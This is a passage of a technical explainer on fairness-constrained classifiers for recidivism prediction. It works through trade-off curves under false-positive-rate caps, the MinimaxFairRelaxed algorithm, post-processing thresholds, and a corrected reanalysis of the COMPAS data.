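Repeating the calculation at different caps gives the trade-off curve, which shows the lowest population error reachable at each cap γ. Flagging nobody results in 448 mistakes, one for each person who reoffends, and each correct flag removes one.

At γ = 0.05, group A's allowance is 15 false positives. Flagging all 150 people at 0.8 would produce 30, so the rule flags half of them. It gets 60 right and 15 wrong, a net reduction of 45 mistakes. Group B's allowance is 12.6. Flagging all 40 people at 0.8 uses 8 of it and avoids a net 24 mistakes. The remaining 4.6 false positives allow the rule to flag 4.6/0.4 = 11.5 people at 0.6, for another 2.3 fewer mistakes. The total is 448 − 45 − 24 − 2.3 = 376.7 mistakes, or an error of 0.377.

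At γ = 0.10, group A is allowed 30 false positives, exactly enough to flag everyone at 0.8, which avoids 90 mistakes. In group B, 17.2 false positives remain after flagging the top band, enough to flag 43 people at 0.6. The top band accounts for 24 avoided mistakes in group B and these 43 people for another 8.6, or 32.6 in total. That leaves 325.4 mistakes across both groups.

| Cap (γ) | Whom the rule flags in A | Whom the rule flags in B | Population error |
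|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody | nobody | 0.448 |
| 0.05 | half of those at 0.8 | all at 0.8, 19% of those at 0.6 | 0.377 |
| 0.10 | all at 0.8 | all at 0.8, 72% of those at 0.6 | 0.325 |
| 0.127 | all at 0.8, 13% of those at 0.6 | all at 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.318 |
| 0.30 | all at 0.8 and 0.6 | all at 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.292 |

When the cap falls inside a risk band, the rule has to flag only some of the people in that band, although they all have the same risk. It can choose them at random, which makes it a randomised classifier, a rule that picks one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. At γ = 0.05, it would pick with equal probability, for each person in group A, between a classifier that flags the top band and one that flags nobody.

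If the rule had to treat everyone in a band alike instead of drawing lots, then at γ = 0.05 it could flag nobody in group A and only the people at 0.8 in group B, and the error would rise from 0.377 to 0.424. Zeng and colleagues find that the best rule may need randomisation whenever many people are exactly at the threshold, which can happen when records consist of a few categories. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that risk varies smoothly, so that almost nobody is exactly at the threshold. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) makes a similar assumption to obtain separate thresholds for each group.

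### Why it falls and flattens

The lowest achievable population error never rises as γ grows, because any rule that satisfies a strict cap also satisfies a looser one. The error is also convex in γ, so it falls steeply at first and then flattens. This happens because the best rule flags the highest-risk people first, which avoids the most mistakes per false positive, and flags people whose risk is closer to 0.5 only as the cap loosens. In the example, tightening the cap from 0.30 to 0.20 adds 15 mistakes per 1,000 people, while tightening it from 0.10 to 0 adds about 123.

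The curve is convex whatever the numbers are. Suppose one rule is best at a cap of 0 and another is best at 0.10, and a fair coin flip determines which rule is applied to each person. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives a short proof that the error rates of such a mixture are the averages of the two rules' rates. The mixture therefore meets a cap of 0.05, and its population error is halfway between 0.448 and 0.325, about 0.387. The best rule at 0.05 must do at least as well, and its error is 0.377. The same reasoning applies to any two points on the curve, so the curve never rises above the straight line between them.

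Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) give a geometric version in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They plot a group's false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the share of its reoffenders that a rule flags on the vertical axis. Starting from a yes/no classifier, a developer can reach any point in a four-sided region by randomising. The corners of the region are flagging nobody, flagging everyone, the classifier, and the classifier with its answers reversed. A cap of γ removes the part of the region to the right of γ, and the most accurate rule still allowed is somewhere on the upper edge of what remains.

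The right end of the curve corresponds to the unconstrained rule. In the example, group A would have a false positive rate of 0.30 without a cap, so caps at or above 0.30 have no effect and the error stays at 0.292. That error depends on how informative the records are. If they contained no useful information beyond a person's group, everyone in group A would have a risk of 0.5 and everyone in group B a risk of 0.37. Flagging people would then not reduce the expected number of mistakes, so the whole curve would be a horizontal line at 0.448.

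At the left end of the curve, where γ = 0, the rule may flag only people who are certain to reoffend, since flagging anyone else risks a false positive. Usually there are no such people, so the best rule flags nobody and its error is the base rate. If some could be identified from the records, the curve would start lower. Suppose that, of the 150 people in group A with a risk of 0.8, 30 were certain to reoffend and the other 120 had a risk of 0.75. The same number would reoffend in total, but the rule could flag the 30 without any false positives, and the curve would start at 0.418.

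### One threshold for both groups

Suppose both groups must share one threshold instead of each having its own. At γ = 0.10, flagging people at 0.8 uses up group A's allowed false positives, so the rule can't flag anyone at 0.6, even in group B. It makes 448 − 90 − 24 = 334 mistakes, for an error of 0.334, compared with 0.325 under separate thresholds. Group B's false positive rate is 8/252 = 0.032, far below the cap.

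| Cap (γ) | Error with separate thresholds | Error with one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.448 | 0.448 |
| 0.05 | 0.377 | 0.391 |
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.334 |
| 0.127 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| 0.30 | 0.292 | 0.292 |

The difference here is modest, and not everyone would call it a loss. With separate thresholds at γ = 0.10, the rule catches about 26 more reoffenders in group B, but it also flags about 17 more people who would not have reoffended. It flags most people in group B whose risk is 0.6 and nobody in group A with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single threshold satisfies one important understanding of equality, which is that everyone should be held to the same standard. It is also an open question whether the law allows separate thresholds.

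In practice, a rule that cannot use a person's group may still be able to guess it from the rest of the record. The best group-blind rule then makes use of the guess, and it is no longer a single threshold on risk. If only group A is at its cap, the Neyman–Pearson argument gives a rule that flags a person with record x when

2p(x) − 1 > λ × P(in A and will not reoffend | x) / P(in A and will not reoffend)

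where p(x) is the risk for that record and λ is a number just large enough to keep group A within the cap. The more typical a record is of people in group A who do not reoffend, the higher the risk must be before the rule flags it. Zeng and colleagues derive the corresponding rule for a limit on the gap between groups.

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, study how relying on such guesses about a person's group affects error. They mainly consider a limit on the gap between groups in true positive rates, the share of actual positives that a classifier catches. The best group-blind rule corrects more strongly when the group is easier to predict from the record. Mistakes in predicting the group therefore add to the unavoidable error, and under a very strict limit the added error can be large enough to rule out useful prediction. In experiments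 reported in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), predictors that used the group were generally more accurate than those that did not, but less fair before the correction.

### A cap on missed reoffenders

A cap on the false negative rate works the same way, except that the strictest cap leads to flagging everyone instead of no one. At γ = 0 the rule flags everyone, and the error is the share of people who do not reoffend, here 0.552. No rule that meets this cap has a lower error unless the records identify some people who are certain not to reoffend. As γ rises, the rule stops flagging people, starting with the least risky. Each group's threshold is the lower of 0.5 and the highest threshold the cap allows.

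If the cap is on the false negative rate instead, it binds first in group B. Without any cap, the best rule misses 90 of group A's 300 reoffenders (30 percent) and 80 of group B's 148 (54 percent). With a cap of 0.30, group A needs no change. In group B the rule may miss only 44.4 reoffenders, so it has to catch 35.6 more. The way to do this with the least added error is to flag 89 people with a predicted risk of 0.4, which adds 53.4 false positives. Population error rises from 0.292 to 0.310, and group B's false positive rate rises from 0.127 to 0.339, higher than group A's.

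### A general theorem from 2026

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, show that group-specific thresholds are optimal for a much wider class of problems. In their setup, a decision-maker wants to maximise a benefit that depends on the decision and on what the person later does. A fairness score measures how the decisions affect each group on average. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule improves the benefit or the fairness score without making the other worse. They prove that every Pareto-optimal rule applies a threshold to the probability of the outcome, separately in each group. The capped problem is a special case in which the benefit is accuracy and the fairness score is the highest false positive rate in any group.

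The theorem assumes that the true probabilities are known and that the developer can choose each group's rule independently. It also allows only one fairness score, so it doesn't cover capping both false positive and false negative rates. Capping both may be impossible anyway. In group A, both rates are 0.30 without a cap, and no rule can lower both. The thresholds involve no lottery because Wilms and Heitz divide risk into ever narrower bins until the one containing the threshold no longer matters. In a population with only four levels of risk, the rule still includes a lottery.

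Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already noted that thresholds remain best when the groups' rates may differ by a fixed amount, and Zeng and colleagues had worked out the rule for any size of gap. Wilms and Heitz therefore slightly understate earlier theorems when they describe them as covering only full equality between groups. Their own theorem's clearer advance is the range of fairness scores it covers, which can be based on the worst-off group, on giving extra weight to disadvantaged groups, or on bringing every group up to a minimum. It also allows for the same decision to help some people and harm others.

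To find the best possible curve, a developer needs to know how risk is distributed within each group, but not each person's risk. The eight counts in the table of groups A and B were enough to draw the whole curve. Applying a rule from the curve is harder because it requires a good estimate of each person's risk.

A threshold can select the people with the lowest probabilities instead of the highest. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a medical treatment that can save people who have a disease but causes severe side effects in people who do not. They built an artificial population of two groups, counted the benefit of treatment as +1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for a patient without it, and measured unfairness as the gap between the groups' average benefits. For gaps above 0.18, the best rule treated the people most likely to be ill in both groups. For smaller gaps, it treated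 people in one group only if their probability of illness was *below* a threshold.

The reason is that the second group gained more from treatment on average, and a rule can close a gap by reducing that group's benefit. The most efficient way is to withhold treatment from the people who would benefit most, because each person left untreated then lowers the average by a large amount. This can happen when a decision's expected effect on the person changes from harm to benefit as the probability rises. It does not happen under a cap on false positive rates, because flagging someone with risk p adds 1 − p to the expected number of false positives. That amount is never negative and is smallest for the riskiest people, so the best rule under the cap always flags them first.

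## Training a classifier to respect the cap

Achieving the best possible curve requires knowing everyone's true risk. A real developer has only a few thousand old records and must use them to fit a model from some family, such as logistic regressions, without exceeding the cap. Ordinary training software has no setting for a cap, but most of it accepts a weight for each person, which sets how much a mistake about that person counts. MinimaxFairRelaxed, an algorithm by Diana and colleagues, adjusts these weights. It fits a model, checks each group's false positive rate, puts more weight on the non-reoffenders in any group above the cap, and fits again.

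### The weights and the update

Diana and colleagues describe the algorithm as a game between a learner, which fits the model, and a regulator, which sets a multiplier λ_k for each group k. Both are steps in one program. The multiplier works as a price on the group's false positive rate, and the program looks for a model that makes this total small:

population error + Σ λ_k × (FPR_k − γ)

The weights follow from working out what a single mistake adds to the total. With n people in the data, any mistake adds 1/n to the population error. A mistake about a non-reoffender in group k is a false positive, so it also adds 1/N_k to that group's false positive rate, where N_k is the number of non-reoffenders in the group. The total charges λ_k for each unit of that rate. The weights are therefore

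1/n for a person who reoffended

1/n + λ_k/N_k for a person in group k who did not

The cap itself drops out of the weights, because λ_k × γ is the same whichever model the learner picks. It comes back in the regulator's step:

new λ_k = max(0, λ_k + η × (FPR_k − γ))

Here η is a step size that shrinks each round. A group's multiplier rises while its false positive rate is above the cap and falls while the rate is below it, but never becomes negative. All multipliers start at zero, so the first round is ordinary training.

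The final randomised classifier uses each round's model with equal probability, so its error rates are the averages of those models' error rates.

### The first rounds, with numbers

We can run the algorithm on the 1,000 people in groups A and B from the previous section, with a cap of 0.10. The step size in round t is 1/√t, as in the proof by Diana and colleagues. Suppose the learner can use a person's group and always finds the exact minimum. It then flags a risk band whenever p/(1 − p) is greater than the weight of a non-reoffender divided by the weight of a reoffender.

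| Round | λ for A | λ for B | Relative weight, A | Relative weight, B | Bands flagged in A | Bands flagged in B | FPR in A | FPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.027 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.127 | 1.67 | 1.504 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| 11 | 0.200 | 0.105 | 1.67 | 1.42 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.127 |

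In round 1, group A's rate is 0.20 above the cap, so its multiplier becomes 0.20. Each of its 300 non-reoffenders now has a weight of 0.001 + 0.20/300 = 0.00167, compared with 0.001 for a reoffender. For people with a risk of 0.6, p/(1 − p) is 1.5, which is less than the weight ratio of 1.67, so the classifier stops flagging them in round 2. The new weights have the same effect as raising group A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.625.

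Group B is only 0.027 above the cap, so its multiplier climbs slowly. In round 10 the learner stops flagging the people at 0.6, and the group's rate drops to 0.032, well under the cap. The multiplier then falls, and the learner flags them again in round 11. The algorithm keeps switching, and no single round gives group B a rate of 0.10. In the long run the learner flags the people at 0.6 in about 72 percent of rounds, which matches the lottery in the best possible rule.

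After 20 rounds, the average false positive rates are 0.110 in group A and 0.113 in group B, and the population error is 0.322. This is lower than 0.325, the best error possible at a cap of 0.10, only because both groups are still slightly over the cap.

Group B's multiplier ends up hovering around 0.126. Barthakur and Chamon (2025) note in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* that a multiplier in a well-behaved problem measures how fast the best achievable result changes as the constraint moves. So tightening group B's cap by one percentage point would add about 0.00126 to the population error, or 1.26 mistakes per 1,000 people.

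### Overlapping groups and negative weights

A Black woman belongs to one group by race and another by sex, so Diana and colleagues add a term to her weight for each group. Suppose 150 of the example's 552 non-reoffenders are women, and round 1 wrongly flags 12 of them, a rate of 0.08. That is under the cap, so the multiplier for women stays at zero. The other 110 false positives are among the 402 men, a rate of 0.274, which gives men a multiplier of 0.174. A man in group A who did not reoffend then has a weight of 0.001 + 0.20/300 + 0.174/402 = 0.0021, compared with 0.00167 for a woman in group A who did not reoffend.

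Capping the rate for each race and each sex does not cap it for every combination of the two. With a cap of 0.10, the tool may wrongly flag 15 of the 150 women, and all 15 could be among, say, 50 women in group A, a rate of 30 percent. *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) redefines overlapping groups as their intersections, such as Asian men or Black women. A developer could give each intersection its own cap, but there would then be more groups with fewer people in each.

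Because a cap's multiplier is never negative, nobody's weight falls below 1/n. Requiring equal rates may mean raising a group's rate, which takes a negative multiplier. Equalising the example's two rates at 0.30 means flagging some people in group B whose risk is only 0.4. The classifier will flag them only if a non-reoffender in that group weighs at most two thirds as much as a reoffender, which requires a multiplier of −0.084 or lower. Below −0.252, the non-reoffender's weight is negative, so training rewards false positives in that group.

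Standard software minimises convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. A negative weight turns part of the bowl upside down, and going downhill may then miss the lowest point. When Diana and colleagues compared their method with equalising error rates on the Broward data, they therefore used a cruder model, the paired regression classifier. It fits one linear regression to the penalty for flagging each person and another to the penalty for not flagging them, then picks the option with the lower predicted penalty. They used it for both methods to keep the comparison fair, although their own method could have used logistic regression.

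### What the theorem promises

Diana and colleagues prove that with K groups, after

T = (1/4ε²) × (1/ε² + 2K)²

rounds, the population error of the randomised classifier is at most ε above the lowest that the model family can reach under the cap, and no group exceeds the cap by more than ε. They prove this for caps on total error and adapt the algorithm to false positive rates by changing the weights. The theorem assumes that the learner finds the model with the smallest weighted number of mistakes in every round.

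The proof uses a known bound on how much worse the regulator's changing multipliers can do than the best fixed ones. A 1996 theorem by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire converts that bound into a result about the average of all the rounds. The cap holds approximately because the proof allows multipliers as high as 1/ε. With a multiplier that high, exceeding the cap by more than ε adds more than 1 to the total. Flagging nobody always satisfies a cap on false positives and gives a total of at most 1, since the population error can't exceed 1. A violation larger than ε therefore always gives a higher total than flagging nobody.

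For six groups and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 2,500 × 10,012², or about 2.5 × 10¹¹, rounds. If each fit took a hundredth of a second, the run would last about 79 years. The number is this large mainly because ε is small. Halving ε multiplies it by about 64, whereas going from six groups to sixty adds only 2 percent. The proof also uses a looser bound than necessary. By the standard analysis of gradient descent, a step size chosen to suit the bound would reduce the number of rounds to roughly K/ε⁴, or 600 million. Either way, a developer has to stop much earlier and check the rates directly. In the example, 20 rounds were enough to get within 0.013 of the cap.

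The permitted excess ε matters more when the cap is strict. With γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a group's false positive rate may reach 0.06, so 20 percent more people may be wrongly flagged than the cap allows. The developer can aim for 0.04 instead, but in the example this raises the lowest possible population error from 0.377 to 0.387.

### Log-loss in place of mistakes

The theorem's main assumption fails for the classifiers used in practice. The count of mistakes, called 0/1 loss, jumps when a prediction crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else. No efficient method is known for minimising it exactly. Logistic regression instead minimises log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.

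Log-loss and the error count can give different weight to the same mistake. For a person who did not reoffend, predicted risks of 0.49 and 0.51 have almost the same log-loss, 0.67 and 0.71, though only the second is a false positive. A predicted risk of 0.95 has a log-loss of 3.0 but still counts as one false positive. Training on log-loss may therefore correct a few confident mistakes and leave many narrow ones. The difference disappears if the model is flexible enough to estimate the weighted probabilities correctly, because applying a threshold of 0.5 to those probabilities gives the fewest weighted mistakes.

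Diana and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm loses its guarantee with log-loss and becomes a "principled heuristic". They tested the substitution by predicting which customers of a Portuguese bank would subscribe to a term deposit. The trade-off between overall error and the worst group's error had a similar shape whether they measured it in log-loss or in mistakes. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset and concerns total error rather than false positive rates.

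The loss the regulator uses also matters. In the bank experiment, both the learner and the regulator used log-loss, so a cap of 0.05 would apply to average log-loss, not to the share of people wrongly flagged. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, avoid this by letting only the learner use a smooth substitute, while the regulator checks the actual rate. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) keeps that division and has the regulator check the rate on separate data.

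Substituting smoothed rates for actual ones may do little harm in practice. In *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025) trained models under several kinds of limit, including caps on false negative rates, while adding noise to protect the privacy of people in the data. They used smoothed rates to update both the model and the multiplier. On census data, the models consistently met the limits when measured by their actual predictions. Checking actual rates during training offered little further benefit.

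### Deciding by random draw

MinimaxFairRelaxed can give two people with identical records different predictions. If a flag can lead to jail, this is hard to justify to the person flagged, because another random draw might not have flagged them. It also complicates an appeal, because running the tool again may give a different prediction.

In the example, the random draw affects only people at 0.6, because every round flags those at 0.8 and no round flags those at 0.4 or 0.2. At 0.6, the draw matters for people in group B and very slightly for those in group A, whom only round 1 flags. Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most m + 1 models is enough for m constraints, so an agency with caps on six groups could publish seven models and the odds of each.

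Another option is to draw one model for everybody, so that everyone faces the same rule. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) studies people who change their records to get a better prediction, and proposes that the developer draw one classifier and reveal it before anyone responds. But the cap then holds only on average over the possible draws, and the one model the agency draws may exceed it. In the example's long-run mixture, the agency has a 72 percent chance of drawing a model that gives group B a rate of 0.127. Drawing again for each person keeps the actual rate close to 0.10 in a large group, but brings back the unequal treatment.

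Defenders of lotteries can also argue that fixed thresholds are arbitrary. With a threshold of 0.5, a person who scores 0.51 is flagged and a nearly identical person who scores 0.49 is not, whereas a lottery can give them nearly equal chances of a flag. In an experiment in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), randomising a classifier to treat similar people alike cut a measure of how differently it treated them from 3.16 to 0.56. It also lowered the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of positives caught, from 0.68 to 0.59. MinimaxFairRelaxed's lottery is not designed for this purpose, so it would treat similar people alike only by chance.

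An agency can avoid the random draw by using a single model. In the example, it could use the model from round 10, which meets the cap in both groups and has an error of 0.334, against 0.325 for the best lottery. *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (2016) reports that deterministic classifiers seem to work better in practice, even though randomised ones meet their constraints more exactly on the training data. Barthakur and Chamon likewise cite evidence that the lack of randomisation is rarely a serious problem. Where a flag can lead to jail, it seems reasonable to accept about nine extra mistakes per 1,000 people in order to treat identical records identically.

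### Setting thresholds after training

A developer may not need the training loop, because the best rule under a cap is a threshold on risk in each group. The developer can train a model for accuracy alone and set the thresholds afterwards, which researchers call post-processing. In a group with 300 non-reoffenders and a cap of 0.10, the developer sorts the non-reoffenders by predicted risk and puts the threshold between the 30th and 31st highest, or at 0.5 if that is higher. To change the cap, the developer only has to reset the thresholds, so one model yields the whole trade-off curve, whereas MinimaxFairRelaxed has to run again for every value of γ.

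Cruz and Hardt (2023) carried out the largest comparison of the two approaches in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, to predict outcomes such as income, health insurance coverage and employment. The fairness requirement was that false positive rates and true positive rates each be equal across racial groups, exactly or within a set tolerance. The methods they compared included some that alter the data before training and some that constrain the training itself.

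Earlier comparisons were often unfair, because one method started from a better model than another or because the methods met the requirement to different degrees. Cruz and Hardt corrected for this with a step they call unprocessing. They took each trained model, constrained or not, and chose new group thresholds for accuracy alone, which showed how good its underlying predictions were. They then took the most accurate model and set its thresholds for every level of tolerance. The resulting curve matched or beat all the other models they trained. Some of those models used the exponentiated gradient reduction, which is closely related to MinimaxFairRelaxed and took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

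Cruz and Hardt tested equal rates rather than caps, used no criminal justice data and did not include MinimaxFairRelaxed. Their result probably carries over, because group thresholds are optimal under a cap for the same reason. Singh and colleagues add some support by proving that ordinary training already achieves the lowest possible error for the worst group if the model family is flexible enough and each person's group can be determined from the records. With a suitable loss, ordinary training also gives probabilities that are accurate within each group, which the thresholds need. However, it does not satisfy a cap on false positives by itself, as group A's rate of 0.30 showed.

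Training under the cap still has two advantages over group thresholds. Group thresholds require each person's group as an input at prediction time, whereas MinimaxFairRelaxed needs the groups only during training. And if the tool has to be a simple checklist, retraining can change which facts count and by how much, while new thresholds only move the cutoff.

Post-processing can also leave some predictions to chance. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) first find, for each group, the best pair of error rates that a trained model can reach. They then mix thresholds at random to reach those rates while changing as few predictions as possible. On the COMPAS data, their method came close to satisfying three equality requirements at once while changing few predictions. A cap would be easier for this method to meet because it limits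 each group's rate separately.

### Newer training methods and the constant classifier

Much recent work on constrained training concerns neural networks, where developers often add a penalty with a fixed weight and hope the result meets the requirement. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against this when a requirement is non-negotiable. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. Each fixed penalty they tried either missed the target or overshot it and lost accuracy. A multiplier that adjusted during training reached the target across a wide range of step sizes.

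In the example, too, group B's false positive rate is 0.127 with a fixed multiplier below 0.126 and 0.032 with one slightly above. A rate in between is possible only with a multiplier of exactly 0.126, where the classifiers with these two rates tie on the learner's objective.

Adjusting the multiplier does not restore the guarantee for neural networks. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found no algorithm with a proof that covers this setting. They compared four algorithms on predicting income in Oklahoma. Because error rates change in jumps, they limited the difference in loss between white and non-white people instead. On new data, the algorithm with the best compromise reduced the gap in error rates from 0.155 with ordinary training to 0.108, while the share of wrong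 predictions rose from 20.9 to 22.3 percent. The algorithm that met its loss constraint most closely had a gap of 0.168, no better than ordinary training.

Very strict requirements again lead to nearly constant classifiers. Barthakur and Chamon trained models on the COMPAS data to give a prescribed share of each racial group a positive prediction. Shares near the middle worked well, but shares of 0.1 and 0.9 produced nearly constant classifiers. This is partly arithmetic, since a rule that flags one person in ten gives the other nine the same answer. The smoothing, which replaced each yes/no prediction with a number between 0 and 1, may also contribute. A model can reach an average of 0.1 by giving everyone 0.1, which flags nobody.

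A model that flags nobody always satisfies a cap on false positives, so a developer should compare the trained model's overall error with the base rate of reoffending, which is the error rate of flagging nobody. In *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026), an ordinary model classified 66.9 percent of people in the COMPAS data correctly. Exponentiated gradient training, with a tolerance of 0.05 on the racial gap in true positive rates, lowered this to 58.6 percent. Flagging nobody would be correct for about 55 percent of the people in ProPublica's table, so the constrained model may have kept less than a third of the ordinary model's advantage over that baseline.

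## The trade-off measured on real recidivism data

Diana and colleagues trained classifiers on the Broward County data under a series of caps on every group's false positive rate. With the cap at 5 percent, the classifier misclassified about 39 percent of people, compared with about 44 percent if nobody had been flagged. That difference depends on how many people in the data reoffended, a number that ProPublica's published file overstates. Other researchers have measured how much of the tool's value is lost by equalising error rates between groups or making a score mean the same thing for each race, and their results range from almost none to nearly all of it.

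### The COMPAS curve

The experiment covers 4,904 people from ProPublica's dataset, which researchers usually call COMPAS, with nine features per person and groups defined by race and by sex. Diana and colleagues used MinimaxFairRelaxed to train new classifiers to predict reoffending within two years, rather than adjusting the COMPAS tool itself. They repeated the training for a range of caps starting at zero.

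The features included race and sex. In a linear classifier, a weight on a group label raises or lowers the score of everyone in the group by the same amount, which is equivalent to moving that group's threshold. The curve therefore applies to a developer who is allowed to treat people differently by race and sex. An agency barred from doing so could face higher errors at the same cap.

Diana and colleagues measured errors on the same people they had used for training. They did this with their smaller datasets to show how well the algorithm optimises. They tested it on new data only with two larger datasets, on bicycle rentals and internet traffic. The errors and false positive rates would probably be somewhat higher for new defendants, especially in small groups.

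With no cap, the classifier wrongly flagged about 37 percent of the non-reoffenders in its worst group. Diana and colleagues show its population error only as a point on a graph, but their minimax model for the same data had an error of at most about 0.325 in every group, and therefore in the whole population. The most accurate classifier of the same kind should do at least as well, so the table uses an estimate of 0.32. The last column gives the error from choosing at random between the two extreme classifiers.

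| Cap on the worst group's FPR | Population error | Fewer mistakes than flagging nobody, per 1,000 people | Error of a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (worst group at 0.37) | about 0.32 | about 120 | about 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 50 | about 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |

The error of 0.44 at a cap of zero is roughly the base rate. In ProPublica's full file, 45 percent of people reoffended, and the share among these 4,904 people must be close to that. So the classifier in the bottom row flags nobody, or almost nobody, and has learned almost nothing from the nine features.

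With the cap at 0.05, the classifier's error is five percentage points lower than the error from flagging nobody. The rise in error from 0.32 without the cap to 0.39 with it removes more than half of the improvement over flagging nobody, though it may seem modest when compared only with the unconstrained classifier.

The gain also limits how many people the capped classifier can have flagged. Five points of 4,904 people is about 245 fewer mistakes, so correct flags outnumbered false ones by about that many. About 2,750 people did not reoffend, and at a cap of 0.05 the classifier could wrongly flag at most 137 of them. It therefore caught at most about 380 of the roughly 2,160 reoffenders, or 18 percent. These numbers are approximate because Diana and colleagues round the errors to two decimal places.

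Most of the reduction in false positives added fairly little error. Cutting the worst group's rate from 0.37 to 0.05 raised population error by about 7 percentage points, or 0.2 points for each point cut from the false positive rate. Cutting it from 0.05 to zero raised error by a full point for each point cut. The theory predicts this steeper rise near zero, because the last people a classifier stops flagging are those most likely to reoffend.

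### What a lottery would have achieved

An agency could meet the cap without any special training. It could take the unconstrained classifier and, for each person, decide by lottery whether to use it or to flag nobody. Using it 13.5 percent of the time brings the worst group's false positive rate down from 0.37 to 0.05. The population error is then

0.135 × 0.32 + 0.865 × 0.44 = 0.42

The trained classifier's error of 0.39 is about three percentage points lower than the lottery's, or roughly 170 fewer mistakes among the 4,904 people. This comparison depends little on the estimate of 0.32 for the unconstrained error. If that error were 0.30, the lottery's error would still be about 0.42.

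The lottery would have to use the unconstrained classifier about 42 percent of the time to reduce its error to 0.39, which would raise the worst group's false positive rate to about 15 percent, three times the cap. The lottery is less effective because it spreads flags across everyone the unconstrained classifier would flag, including people only slightly more likely than not to reoffend, while training under the cap reserves flags for the people at highest risk.

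Diana and colleagues describe their curve as "nearly-convex". The best possible curve is exactly convex, so at some caps the algorithm must have failed to find the best available rule. An agency could reduce the overall error at those caps by choosing at random between the classifiers on either side.

### Too many reoffenders in the file

The base rate used for the curve is probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica built the two-year file that most researchers use. ProPublica collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if they had received their COMPAS score by 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people scored after that date who had not reoffended, but it kept those who had.

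All 998 people in the file whom COMPAS scored after 1 April 2014 are reoffenders. Suppose COMPAS scored two people in September 2014, and police arrested one of them again in 2015. The file includes that person as a reoffender but leaves out the other, because nobody yet knew whether he would go two years without an arrest.

Barenstein removed all 998 reoffenders, which reduced the number of reoffenders from 3,251 to 2,253 and left the number of non-reoffenders unchanged. The last two rows below follow from the published counts.

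| | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| COMPAS false positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| COMPAS false negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Share of COMPAS flags that were right | 61% | 52% |
| COMPAS population error | 34.6% | 34.2% |
| Error of flagging nobody | 45.1% | 36.2% |

The false positive rate could not change, since it depends only on people who did not reoffend. The false negative rate barely changed, because COMPAS had given medium or high scores to 62 percent of the extra reoffenders who were removed and 63 percent of the rest. The gap ProPublica found between Black and white defendants therefore remains, with false positive rates still at 45 and 23 percent in the corrected file.

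The file has other flaws. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found that 3.75 percent of the matches in a random sample of 400 cases were wrong. It also left out the last 756 people on its list, and Barenstein could not determine why. He left them out too, so that his file would differ from ProPublica's in only one respect.

### COMPAS against flagging nobody

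The two base rates lead to very different judgements of COMPAS, although its own population error hardly moves. At the published base rate, that error was 0.346. With the corrected base rate and ProPublica's error rates for all defendants, the identity for population error gives

0.362 × 0.374 + 0.638 × 0.3235 = 0.342

COMPAS's two error rates are similar in size, so changing the mix of reoffenders and non-reoffenders has little effect on their average. But the error rate from flagging nobody equals the base rate, which is nearly nine points lower in the corrected file. Compared with flagging nobody, COMPAS's error rate is about 10 points lower in the published file (753 fewer mistakes) and 2 points lower in the corrected file (130 fewer mistakes among 6,216 people).

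Only 52 percent of COMPAS's flags were right, so they removed barely more mistakes than they added. Among white defendants, 49 percent were right, and COMPAS made about 19 more mistakes than a rule that flagged none of them. Among Black defendants, whose corrected base rate is 43 percent, it made about 160 fewer mistakes than such a rule.

This does not show that the scores are nearly worthless. ProPublica chose to count medium scores as flags, and Barenstein found that reoffending was lower in the corrected file at every score from 1 to 10, so a higher threshold would make fewer mistakes on the corrected data. COMPAS also ranks people by risk, and a single count of mistakes ignores most of that ranking.

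Diana and colleagues probably used uncorrected data, since a corrected file would have given an error near 0.36 at a cap of zero instead of 0.44. Their curve would then start about eight points lower. A rough calculation gives an idea of the rest. Suppose the classifier at a cap of 0.05 wrongly flags 5 percent of non-reoffenders and misses 82 percent of reoffenders, and that removing the extra reoffenders leaves both rates unchanged, as it did for COMPAS. Its error would be

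0.362 × 0.82 + 0.638 × 0.05 = 0.33

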